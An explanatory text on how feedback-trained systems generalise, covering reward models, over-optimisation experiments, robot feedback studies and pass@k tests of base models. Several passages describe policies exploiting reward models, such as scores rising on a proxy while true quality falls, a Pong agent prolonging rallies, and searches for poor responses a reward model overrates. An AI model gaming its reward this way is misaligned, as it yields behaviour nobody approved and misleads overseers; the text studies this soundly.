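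Practice with the spoon on other errands helps with the drawer errand only if the robot uses the same grasping skill for every errand. If it has learned each errand as a separate routine, that practice does little. We can't tell which is true from the formula for the best policy, because it applies to one prompt at a time and requires the rewards for responses to that prompt. If a prompt never appears in training, the reward doesn't directly change the model's answer to it, and any change comes from weights shared with other prompts.

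InstructGPT's French may have improved in this way, which would count as generalisation. In shaping, by contrast, judges reward the early stages of the behaviour and eventually the behaviour itself, as they did with the backflip.

### Scoring what nobody has judged

A reward model scores anything the policy does, even if people have never judged anything like it. If an unfamiliar behaviour gets a high score, training will reinforce it. The policy may then learn a behaviour that no person approved, only because the reward model generalised from the judgements it had.

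The robot's errands show how this could go wrong. Suppose the reward model is additive, with one number for the object and one for the destination. Judges have given a score of 1 to taking the phone to the tray, the cup to the sink and the cup to the tray. For the phone and the sink, the model predicts

- s(phone, sink) = s(phone, tray) + s(cup, sink) − s(cup, tray) = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

The model gives the maximum score for putting the phone in the water. Every judgement behind this score was reasonable, but the model cannot represent that water ruins phones and not cups.

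Because of the exponential in the formula, mistakes like this can have large effects. In the example of the one-in-a-million behaviour, a reward advantage of 1.5 led to a final probability of 77%, while an advantage of 1.0 would have led to about 2%. Overestimating the advantage by half a point would therefore be enough to turn a rare behaviour into the policy's usual one.

Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when all the comparisons are collected before training, so that the reward model gets no new ones as the policy changes. They replaced the human judges with a program that compared clips by the true reward. Results were poor on many of the tasks. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The early comparisons had taught the reward model only part of what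 the game rewards, and that part became misleading once the policy played differently. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) includes a separate error term for this mismatch, which arises because the reward model learns from the outputs of earlier policies but training relies on its scores for the current one.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) gives a clearer example. The experiment used a square map with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right, and a program again stood in for the human judge. During training, the agent started in the lower left corner, so it rarely went near the trap. A reward model trained only on the places the agent had visited wrongly extended the good region up and to the right, past the goal. When the agent started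 in the upper right corner instead, it never completed the task and had a failure rate of 75%.

Their solution was to get judgements on behaviour that had not happened yet. They trained a model of how the environment works and used it to generate imaginary behaviour for the judge to label. They looked for four kinds:

- behaviour on which several reward models disagreed;
- behaviour with a high predicted reward, which might expose undeserved scores;
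- behaviour with a low predicted reward, which might include dangers;
- behaviour unlike anything labelled so far.

With these labels, the reward model correctly classified every unsafe state in the test, and the agent never entered the trap. The team had designed the map to favour unrestricted questions like these, so the size of the improvement is not a guide to other tasks. The reward model learned that the trap was dangerous from the judge's labels for positions in and around it. The method has people judge a wider range of states, so the reward model has to extrapolate less.

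The method also needs a good model of the environment. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, acknowledge that such a model can be hard to obtain for complex visual scenes. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) describes a later version with real people, who spent 160 hours exploring a three-dimensional environment safely and 10 hours giving feedback on hypothetical behaviour. The resulting agent learned to collect objects with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts during training than a conventional reinforcement learning agent.

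### Too much optimisation

Even a reward model that is right most of the time can fail if a policy is trained hard enough to raise its score. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Measuring it takes more human judgements than most teams can afford, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses, then optimised policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

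The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, even while the proxy's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score roughly followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling;
- d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

with a and b fitted separately for each method. In the best-of-n formula, the gain is greatest at d = a/(2b) and has disappeared by d = a/b. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance, whereas Hopper had needed only 900. But Hopper's reward model had a single behaviour to score, and these proxies had to score answers to all kinds of instructions.

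The KL penalty did not solve the problem in this setup. It limited how far the policy moved, much as ending training early would have, but it did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

Making a rare behaviour common requires a large change in the policy. In the worked example, raising the behaviour's probability from one in a million to 77% gives a KL divergence of about 10. Best-of-n reaches the same divergence at about n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried, yet 60,000 attempts would include the behaviour only about 6% of the time. The same KL divergence can correspond to very different changes in behaviour, and Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare methods.

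How far a policy can safely go depends on how many comparisons support the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

- gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, letting the policy move further cannot raise this limit, and in practice may make things worse. Extra comparisons also raise the limit slowly because of the logarithm. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 37%.

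The proof assumes that the reward of each response is independent of all the others, so the reward model can't generalise to responses that have not been compared. Aouad and colleagues found that the predicted growth with M closely fitted their experiments, in which a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the judgements. But they tested the reward models on prompts that were not in the training data, so every gain they measured involved responses that no comparison had covered. The reward models must therefore have generalised to some extent, and the close fit supports the predicted curve more than it supports the independence assumption. They also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool instead of training a policy, so their experiments leave out the gradual change that can make a rare behaviour likely enough to appear.

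### Reward models outside their training data

Recent reward models still make serious mistakes on unfamiliar responses. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to search for poor responses that a reward model would score highly. It found them even for one of the largest models available, Nemotron 340B. Here too, adding these missing cases to the reward model's training data made it more robust.

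*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models, also reports that prompts from outside the reward model's data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. The team restricted this stage of training to prompts from that data and left out mathematics, after an early run that included it lost 2% on a mathematics competition benchmark. Larger reward models worked better on unfamiliar responses. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports reward model accuracy of only 72.3% in one experiment, even when both the prompts and the responses resembled the training data. Some systems train the policy directly on comparisons, which gives them only an implicit reward model. The survey reports that implicit reward models generalise even less well to another model's responses, with accuracy up to 7% lower.

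Ordinary tests can miss such failures because they usually draw new examples from the same source as the training data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which a reward model learns from preferences in one domain and then predicts preferences in domains it was not trained on.

A judge that is more accurate on a fixed test is not always better for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two kinds of language-model judge for creative writing. One kind wrote out its reasoning before choosing the better of two stories, and the other gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached higher peak ratings. One policy trained with a reasoning judge rose to a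 rating of 803 and then fell to 501. The judges also differed in how they had been trained, so the written reasoning may not explain these results.

The ratings came from a larger model trained on Reddit votes, which agreed with those votes on 79% of new pairs of human-written stories. As a policy's writing changes, this reference model also has to score stories unlike those it was trained on. The gold models in the other experiments have the same weakness. When a gold score falls, the policy may have become worse, or it may be producing outputs that the gold model scores unreliably. New human judgements of the later outputs would help to distinguish these two explanations, but none of these experiments collected them.

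A reward model can keep working when the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used answers from four other models to adjust a language-model judge so that its stated confidence matched how often answers were correct. It then froze the judge and used it to train a fifth model. Across 25,600 responses in each run, the judge's average reward never rose above the share of answers that were correct. This result concerns correctness, which was checked against an answer key and may be easier to judge consistently than whether a person would prefer one story to another.

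For human preferences, the usual safeguard is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues recommended after the Pong experiment. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds with small language models. In each round, the latest policy produced new pairs of responses, a gold model labelled them, and the team trained a new reward model, then retrained the policy. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, and keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked much better than using only the newest. For most versions of the method, the gains diminished after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

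## What have systems adapted by feedback done beyond their feedback data?

The Hopper backflip experiment left open whether feedback also improves behaviour that nobody judged. Later experiments have tested robots and language models on tasks, objects or languages that were missing from part of their training. To interpret a success, we need to know which part of the training lacked them, and who or what gave the feedback. In many of the best-known robot experiments, a model or a program gave the feedback.

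### Practising the missing combination

Ge, Macaluso and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Adaptation from Foundation Model Feedback*, taught a simulated robot arm two tasks, using 100 demonstrations of each: packing objects of different shapes into a brown box, and putting coloured blocks into coloured bowls. The team then asked it to put the shaped objects into the coloured bowls, which no demonstration had shown. The arm got 33.8% of these placements right. It scored 17.8% on a stricter test, in which it received each new instruction only after carrying out the previous one correctly.

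The team then had the arm produce its own practice data:

1. The arm receives random instructions of the form "put _ in _" and tries to follow them, often doing something else instead.
2. CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, compares the scene before and after each attempt and picks the instruction that best fits what the arm actually did.
3. The team discards attempts for which CLIP finds only a weak match and fine-tunes the policy on the rest.

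In one attempt, the robot arm was told to put the letter T in the cyan bowl but put the letter A in the blue bowl. CLIP relabelled this as "put letter A to blue bowl", so the failed attempt became a correct demonstration of a different task. CLIP described each attempt instead of rating it, and no person judged any of them.

After this practice, the arm got 51.0% of placements right, and 35.0% on the stricter test. But it had practised the new task itself, putting shaped objects into bowls. Ge and colleagues do not report keeping any pair of shape and bowl out of the practice, so the arm may already have practised the pairs in the test. The test before the practice was the fair test of a held-out combination, and the arm failed most of it. If the team had discarded every attempt that put a star in the yellow bowl, for example, that pair would still have been a fair test afterwards.

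The improvement also depended heavily on the amount of practice. With 10 recorded runs in each scene, each with five instructions, the arm got 36.0% of placements right, barely more than with no practice. With 20 runs it got 37.6%, and with 40 it got 51.0%. We would expect this if the arm was learning pairs one at a time, although a general rule might take just as much practice to learn.

CLIP generalised better than the policy. After fine-tuning on the same two original tasks, it could still recognise shaped objects in bowls, perhaps because its pretraining on captioned images included similar scenes. The method relies on this difference because CLIP, as the judge, has to recognise combinations that the policy can't yet carry out.

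The method had a larger effect on a real arm, where practice raised success at putting shapes in bowls from 14% to 70% for a policy trained in simulation on the two original tasks. A policy that had already learned to put shapes in bowls in simulation improved about as much with practice on the real arm, from 24% to 82%. Since this second policy had no new combination to learn, most of the first policy's gain probably came from adapting to real objects and cameras.

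Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, also had robots practise new tasks, but with a reward. They first trained a model on demonstrations to predict d, the number of steps left before the robot reaches its goal. The reward for each action is then the predicted progress:

- r = d(before the action) − d(after the action).

On LanguageTable, a tabletop set-up for robots that follow written instructions, adding 10% more robot time for practice raised success from 45% to 75%, while collecting eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. The team also reports that robots learned skills far beyond those in the demonstrations. But the feedback data covered these skills, because the robots practised them and earned rewards for them. As with CLIP, the judge had to generalise first, because predictions learned from old tasks had to give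 useful rewards on new ones.

### New colours and shapes

In *FOSSIL*, McCallum, Parekh and Suglia (2025) trained agents in a simple grid world to pick up an object or put it next to another, then tested them on held-out combinations of colour and shape that had never been the goal in training. The policy was a small transformer trained from scratch, so it had no earlier skill at these tasks.

A planning program supplied about 12,000 demonstrations for each task. In a second version of the data, about two-thirds of the demonstrations included random wrong moves, which the planner then corrected. Another program commented on the agent's actions and explained mistakes, such as picking up the wrong object. The policy received these comments as part of its input while learning to predict the next action. Some versions of the policy received a numerical reward instead of comments, and others received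 both.

The table gives success rates on the held-out tests. The ranges cover the different versions of the training.

| What was new in the test | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| combination of goal colour and shape | 15–17% | 68–72% |
| goal colour | 14% | 67–69% |
| location of the object | 3–5% | 14–21% |
| more complex sequences of instructions | 10–44% | 59–72% |
| room layout | 70–75% | 78–81% |
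| number of obstacles | 82–83% | 82–88% |

The first row tests systematicity, and the others test productivity. The wrong moves alone did not help with new combinations of colour and shape, since success was 16.9% without them and 15.1% with them. Adding feedback to the same data raised success to about 70%. But for longer instructions, the more varied demonstrations raised success from 10.0% to 44.4% before any feedback was added, so the gain in that row is only partly due to feedback.

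The first two rows are weaker evidence than they seem that feedback taught a rule for combining colours and shapes, because such a rule could not explain why agents did almost as well with colours that had never been a goal in training. The policy's pretrained language encoder might have helped with new colour words, but the agents without feedback used the same encoder and scored only 14%.

A more likely reason is that agents also received feedback during the test. An agent that picked up the wrong object could learn this from the comment and try another. When the team withheld the comments on familiar tasks, the performance of agents trained on comments alone collapsed. The high scores on new combinations may therefore partly measure how well an agent uses comments during the test. Testing agents on the same combinations without comments or rewards would show how much of the rule they had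 learned.

### Five million human judgements

Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) used human judges on a much larger scale in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their agents moved around a simulated house, followed spoken-style instructions and answered questions. The agents first learned by imitating people in the same role. Raters then watched recordings and marked moments when the agent, or a person in its role, made progress or went wrong. They made about 5.1 million marks across 364,690 episodes.

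Free-form episodes are hard to compare because their rooms and requests differ, so the team had raters mark moments within a single episode. If a rater marked progress between two moments, the reward model learned to score the later one higher, using the same Bradley-Terry formula as for Hopper's clips. The agent's reward at each step was the change in this score, so it gained reward by picking up the right object and lost reward by dropping it.

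The team tested these agents on six scripted tasks with automatic scores that were not used in training. On one of them, "put X next to Y", further imitation no longer improved performance, but reinforcement learning from the human judgements roughly doubled the success rate. In live sessions, people judged 89% of the agent's interactions successful, about 93% of the rate for people in the same role.

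These results show that human feedback can improve many behaviours at once, but they are weak evidence that it taught new ones. During data collection, people could ask the agent for almost anything, and one asked it to put a tissue roll in the bathtub. Placing one object by another was probably a common request. The scripted test had new wording and automatic scoring, but it did not necessarily require a new behaviour. The imitation-trained agent could already do the task, about half as often as the agent trained with feedback, so the simplest explanation is that feedback made an existing ability more reliable.

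Agents trained directly on the six scripted tasks, with the automatic scores as rewards, did well on those tasks but poorly on 162 scenarios taken from sessions in which people had tried to challenge an agent. The agents trained on human judgements did better on these scenarios, but they had also practised a much wider range of instructions. That alone could explain the difference, so it may not be due to using human judgements instead of automatic rewards.

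### Corrections and coaching

Recent robot policies begin with much more varied training, and people can give them more informative feedback than a rating by taking over the controls or explaining what went wrong. Such corrections can work very well on the task being corrected. *BEE* (2026) uses them to predict how a person would change a proposed movement, and keeps the policy close to that prediction wherever people's corrections are consistent. Its average success rate was 91.2%, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods with the same amount of practice.

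Whether a correction carries over to other situations depends on what the robot learns from it. When a simulated robot needed help in *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), a person took control and described the problem in words. Fine-tuning the policy on the corrected movements, with only five to eight corrections per task, improved the robot's performance from the same starting positions but not when the objects or the kitchen changed. We would expect this pattern from retrieval.

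The team's own method turned the same corrections into rules. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, worked out what the person was trying to achieve and wrote it as a cost:

- cost = gate × (correction + λ · task).

The gate is 1 when the correction applies and 0 otherwise. The correction term measures how badly a movement breaks the rule, for example by bringing a mug too close to a coffee machine. The task term, weighted by λ, rewards progress. In a new scene, the model finds the relevant objects again. The robot's policy proposes several movements, and the system picks the one with the lowest cost.

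These rules worked with new object positions and in new kitchens. A real robot arm completed 61.0% of its task stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. In a separate test, a rule learned from one correction prevented the arm from hitting a coffee machine's steam handle in all 10 new scenes, even though the team deliberately steered the arm towards it.

Here, human feedback led to the right behaviour in situations that nobody had corrected, but the policy itself never changed. The behaviour generalised because the rule refers to objects and distances instead of particular movements, and because the vision-language model could find those objects. Bahety and colleagues also supplied the basic form of the rules, so the experiment does not show that a policy would discover such a rule by itself from corrections.

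Coaching can also help a robot put familiar skills in the right order. In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noticed that robots often stalled partway through long kitchen tasks even though they could usually perform the separate steps. They had a vision-language model coach the robot by choosing each next step from a prepared list. They kept the successful attempts and replaced the step-by-step advice with the original instruction for the whole task. After they fine-tuned the robot's policy on this data, the robot worked without the coach.

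Across 18 simulated tasks, the robot's success rate rose from 47.4% to 59.3%. It reached 49.4% with the same amount of task data from human demonstrations, and 51.9% with data from the robot's own uncoached successes. The best result came with a coach that was given a description of the scene. With a coach given only camera images, the rate reached 56.8%. The test used new kitchens but no new tasks.

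Tao and colleagues conclude that the robot already had the skills and lacked only the next step. During training, they froze the part of the network that produces movements. This supports their conclusion but does not settle it, because the frozen part takes its input from another part that did change, and different input could make it produce movements it had not produced before.

In the test on stalled robots, naming the correct next step made the robot 4.6 times as likely to complete it within the time limit. This was a gain of 10.5 percentage points, so success rose from about 3% to about 13%. The robots still failed in most cases, although they performed individual skills successfully in about 79% to 86% of ordinary tests. Some must have stalled for reasons other than not knowing the next step, such as having an arm or an object in an awkward position.

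People can coach robots in the same way. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that a person can talk through an unfamiliar task, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. A higher-level policy trained on that coaching can then give the robot its next instruction, so that it can do the task alone. Because the task is by then part of the feedback data, how well the robot follows the coach the first time is a better test of generalisation.

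The team interprets success on such tasks as a new combination of known skills. That is plausible but difficult to check, because the training data included demonstrations on many robots, failed attempts, videos of people doing tasks and general data from the internet. Even if no robot demonstration involved an air fryer, the videos might have shown people using one, and the robot might have practised opening something similar. It therefore isn't enough to check whether a task's name appears in the training set.

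A stricter test is whether corrections on one task help with another. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) sets out an experiment in which participants correct a robot with advice such as "grasp the cup from the top" as it places a cup upright on a table. The robot then has to place a box upright on a shelf, with or without the skills saved from the first task. Comparing the two conditions can show whether the advice carried over. The tasks are similar, though, so a positive result would not show whether such advice also helps with less similar tasks.

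### New languages and new kinds of text

InstructGPT is still the best-known case of a language model doing more than its human feedback covered. It followed instructions in other languages even though its fine-tuning data was almost entirely in English, but it often replied in English, possibly because of that data. This fits the idea that GPT-3 had already learned the languages and that feedback added only a tendency to follow instructions.

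Li, Yong and Bach (2024) studied transfer between languages more systematically in *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They trained models on pairs of English texts to prefer the non-toxic text in each pair. A language model had generated the pairs, so this was not direct human feedback. In one small multilingual model, the share of toxic continuations fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages.

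The team also looked for the mechanism and found that some units inside the model both responded to toxic content and made toxic words more likely in several languages. Training on English reduced the activity of these units, which made the model less toxic in the other languages too. The effect in a given language could be predicted from how well the model matched sentences in that language with their English translations.

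This result is good evidence of generalisation beyond the feedback data, and it comes with an explanation of how that happened. But the connection between languages came from pretraining, and the feedback weakened something the model already had. The result therefore does not show that English feedback could teach a skill the model lacked in every language. It is also not evidence of compositional generalisation, because the model did not have to combine separate skills in a new way.

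*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared reinforcement learning from human feedback with training on example responses alone. In one test, models trained to summarise Reddit posts had to summarise news articles. Reinforcement learning led to better results on unfamiliar inputs, especially those that differed more from the training data. It also made the models' outputs much less varied.

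The feedback training covered summarising but not news articles, though the pretraining data probably included plenty of news. The improvement may mean that feedback taught the models something general about good summaries, or that they became more consistent at producing a kind of summary they could already write. The second explanation would fit the loss of variety. Comparing average quality before and after feedback isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

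More recent experiments on language models, such as Qu's with string operations, have better control over what is new. But most use automatic rewards, because a program can check thousands of answers to an artificial problem at almost no cost. Studies that use human judgements tend to start with a model whose earlier training data is too large or too poorly documented to search completely. They also tend to hold out a broad category, such as a language or a type of text, instead of a specific combination of skills.

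## Could the system already do it before the feedback?

A behaviour first noticed after feedback training may have existed before it. Researchers check for this by searching the base model's training data for the behaviour or something close to it, and by running the base model many times to see whether it produces the behaviour unaided. Either check can show that the behaviour predates the feedback, but failing to find it does not prove that the feedback introduced it.

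### Searching the training data

The simplest search looks for exact matches. Researchers split a test question into short runs of consecutive words and look for the same runs in the training data. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, used runs of eight words to check 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They searched the web as a stand-in for the training data of six language models. They flagged a question if the results contained more than 30% of its runs and the correct answer word for word. They flagged 13.8% of the questions and call this figure a lower bound, because the search misses paraphrases and does not cover everything the models trained on.

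A search for shared runs of eight words can miss paraphrases, which is a serious gap. "How many weeks are there in 91 days?" and "A voyage lasts 91 days, so give its length in weeks" share no such run. To catch these cases, researchers can compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network assigns to passages so that similar meanings usually lie close together. But closeness often reflects subject matter more than method. A recipe that divides 91 grams of flour among seven people needs the same arithmetic as the voyage question, yet a passage about sea travel will probably lie closer to the question. A model could have learned the procedure from the recipe, and neither search would find that recipe.

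Reddy and Karmakar also tested whether the models had memorised the questions' wording by having GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions. Average accuracy across the six models fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases, and to 54.5% when the questions described their subjects indirectly. We would expect these drops if the models had partly learned the original wording. However, GPT-4o's own accuracy rose from 58.8% to 67.7% on the paraphrases, so the rewriting may have changed how hard the questions were.

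In another test, the researchers hid one wrong answer and asked the models to supply it. The models reproduced it exactly 14.2% of the time on average, which is hard to do without having seen the question. The researchers also report signs of memorisation for 72.5% of questions, but that figure counts cases where a model restored a single missing word, which a good language model can often do from context.

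For a few models, such as Olmo 3, researchers can search the actual training data because the developers publish it. A tool called OLMoTrace finds passages there that match a model's output word for word. Having the actual data removes the doubt about what was in it, but word-for-word matching still misses paraphrases. Other tools estimate how much each training document influenced an output. They could in principle detect a shared procedure, but they need a lot of computation to run on trillions of tokens and give only approximate answers.

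Data from the later training stages is easier to check because the team doing the training chose it. In *Watch and Learn*, Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to work out rules from example images, and left out benchmarks that reused images from their training set. That rules out one source of overlap, but the models may still have seen similar images in pretraining.

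### Counting successes

Sampling tests the ability itself. Researchers give the base model many attempts at each problem and usually report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, start with n attempts, of which c are correct, and imagine picking k of them at random. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(n, k) possible picks, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The estimate is therefore

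- pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Suppose a model makes four attempts and gets one right. Three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of 25% into the first formula would instead give 1 − 0.75² ≈ 44%. On average, this shortcut underestimates pass@2, while the estimate from Chen and colleagues is correct.

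Large values of k make rare successes count for a lot. If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, then

- pass@64 = 1 − 0.99^64 ≈ 47%;
- pass@256 = 1 − 0.99^256 ≈ 92%.

A model that fails every time may still have some ability. If it fails 64 times in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 4.6%. This is the rate p at which 64 straight failures would happen 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − p)^64 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/64). A model with that success rate would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts. If it failed all 256, the limit would drop to about 1.2%.

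These figures also depend on the model's temperature setting. Higher temperatures make its answers more varied. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The prompt can matter too. GPT-3, for example, needed careful prompting to do tasks that InstructGPT did readily. A score of zero therefore applies only to the prompt and settings tested.

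### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning with automatic rewards adds new abilities. They compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the base model could also solve nearly everything that the trained model solved.

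A model can get better on average while losing some of its rarer solutions. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 20% of attempts and another on 1%. Training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern during training. In one run, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

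The trained models' less varied answers don't fully explain why they were worse at large k. Raising the temperature until the trained model's answers were as varied as the base model's helped a little, but the base model still did better. A model that had learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, clearly beat its base model at every k. So pass@k can detect a gain when training brings in solutions from outside.

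Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit on what these trained models can do. Their pass@k curves support the narrower conclusion that the methods they tested mostly made models more reliable at finding solutions the base model could already find. They also found that the base model gave the trained model's answers probabilities similar to those of its own likely answers, but this comparison covered only two competition problems.

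### Lucky guesses

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) objects that when the answer is a number, a model with enough attempts will sometimes get it right by chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would be right once in 1,000 attempts on average. Its pass@k would be about 12% at k = 128, 64% at k = 1,024 and 99.97% at k = 8,192.

This makes results at very large k hard to interpret. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that a base model solved 93.3% of the AIME 2024 problems within 8,192 attempts, compared with 83.3% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. The random program would solve more than either. Language models don't choose numbers uniformly at random, so this doesn't mean they were guessing, but correct final answers alone can't rule that out.

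Yue and colleagues used much smaller values of k for most of their tests. To check for lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models solved. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. In AIME 2024, it had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. They found the same crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

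*Beyond Pass@k* proposes a different measure, Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. With τ = 1%, the random program would score close to zero given enough attempts. But a model that could really solve a problem once in 200 attempts would get no credit for it either. Cover@τ measures whether an ability is reasonably reliable, so it can't show whether the base model had it at all.

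### Gains that an average hides

Easy problems can hide gains because the base model already solves them. If it solves 477 of 500 problems within 256 attempts, training can add at most 23, and solving a few of those will hardly change the average. Losses on other problems can also cancel out the gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training with automatic rewards. Some that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a growing number of others stopped being solvable. A model can therefore learn to solve new problems even while its pass@256 falls.

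Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on problems it solved more often could lower it. But eight failures are weak evidence that the model can't solve a problem, since they are compatible with a success rate of up to about 31%.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems into easy, reachable, boundary and out of reach, based on how the base model does on them. It argues that the losses come mainly from boundary problems, which the base model rarely solves. Training may settle on a common wrong approach before the model has produced the rare correct one. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training can shrink the set of solvable problems at some stages and expand it at others.

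### Longer and staged training

Ordinary training may stop too soon to expand what a model can solve. *The Invisible Leash* tested ProRL, a model whose developers had trained it for longer than usual and reported that this did expand what it could solve. The longer training made it more reliable. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, it was right on 96% of first attempts, compared with 12% for its base model. In a task that involved counting legs, ProRL solved 28% of the problems on the first attempt and the base model solved 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% and ProRL only 30%. Because the answers were numbers, which can be guessed, some of the base model's later successes may have been luck.

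Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, think the problem is a lack of useful feedback on hard problems. In GRPO, a common training method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the group's average reward r̄:

- advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

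where σ is the spread of rewards in the group and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every reward is zero, and so is every advantage. The reward then gives training no reason to prefer one attempt to another. For G independent attempts, the probability of a useful mixture of successes and failures is

- 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

With eight attempts and a success rate of 1%, this is about 8%. With a success rate of 0.01%, it is about 0.08%.

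Their method tries to bring hard problems within reach before the reinforcement learning begins. In each of three rounds, they

1. sample the model up to 256 times per problem, to find the problems it rarely or never solves;
2. train it on a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems;
3. apply reinforcement learning with automatic rewards to a wider set of problems.

Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points on average, but the effect ranged from a loss of 18.2 points to a gain of 24.4.

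The base models failed to solve 538 problems, counting each model's failures separately, and the trained models solved 226 of these after the staged training. The base models would have solved some of them in a second set of 256 attempts, because a model with a success rate of 0.5% fails 256 times in a row about 28% of the time. But luck should produce about as many losses as gains. The totals imply that the trained models failed on only 38 problems that their base models had solved, so luck can't explain the difference between 226 gains and 38 losses.

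The staged training clearly increased what these models could solve within 256 attempts, but the reinforcement learning may not be the cause. Cai and colleagues do not report a version trained only on the teacher's solutions, and Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model raises pass@k. Some of the starting scores also look too low. One base model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, yet it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 16.7% within 256. If the test's format or length limit lowered its score, some of the gain may have come from learning to work within them.

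### Agents that search for answers

Some tasks let a model act several times before it answers, for example by searching for information. More attempts may not make up for too few actions, so *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proposes PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each allows up to T rounds of action. The paper estimates it with the formula from Chen and colleagues, using a separate set of attempts for each T. With T = 0, it is ordinary pass@k.

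One study compared three versions of a language model with 7 billion parameters: the base model, a version trained to imitate 200 worked examples, and a version trained with reinforcement learning on the same 200 questions. The reward was automatic, 1 if the final answer matched the correct one and 0 otherwise. The test had three sets of 100 questions. The first contained mathematics problems, with no search tool. The second asked for comparisons, which require two independent searches. The third asked questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where the model must identify the director before looking up the nationality.

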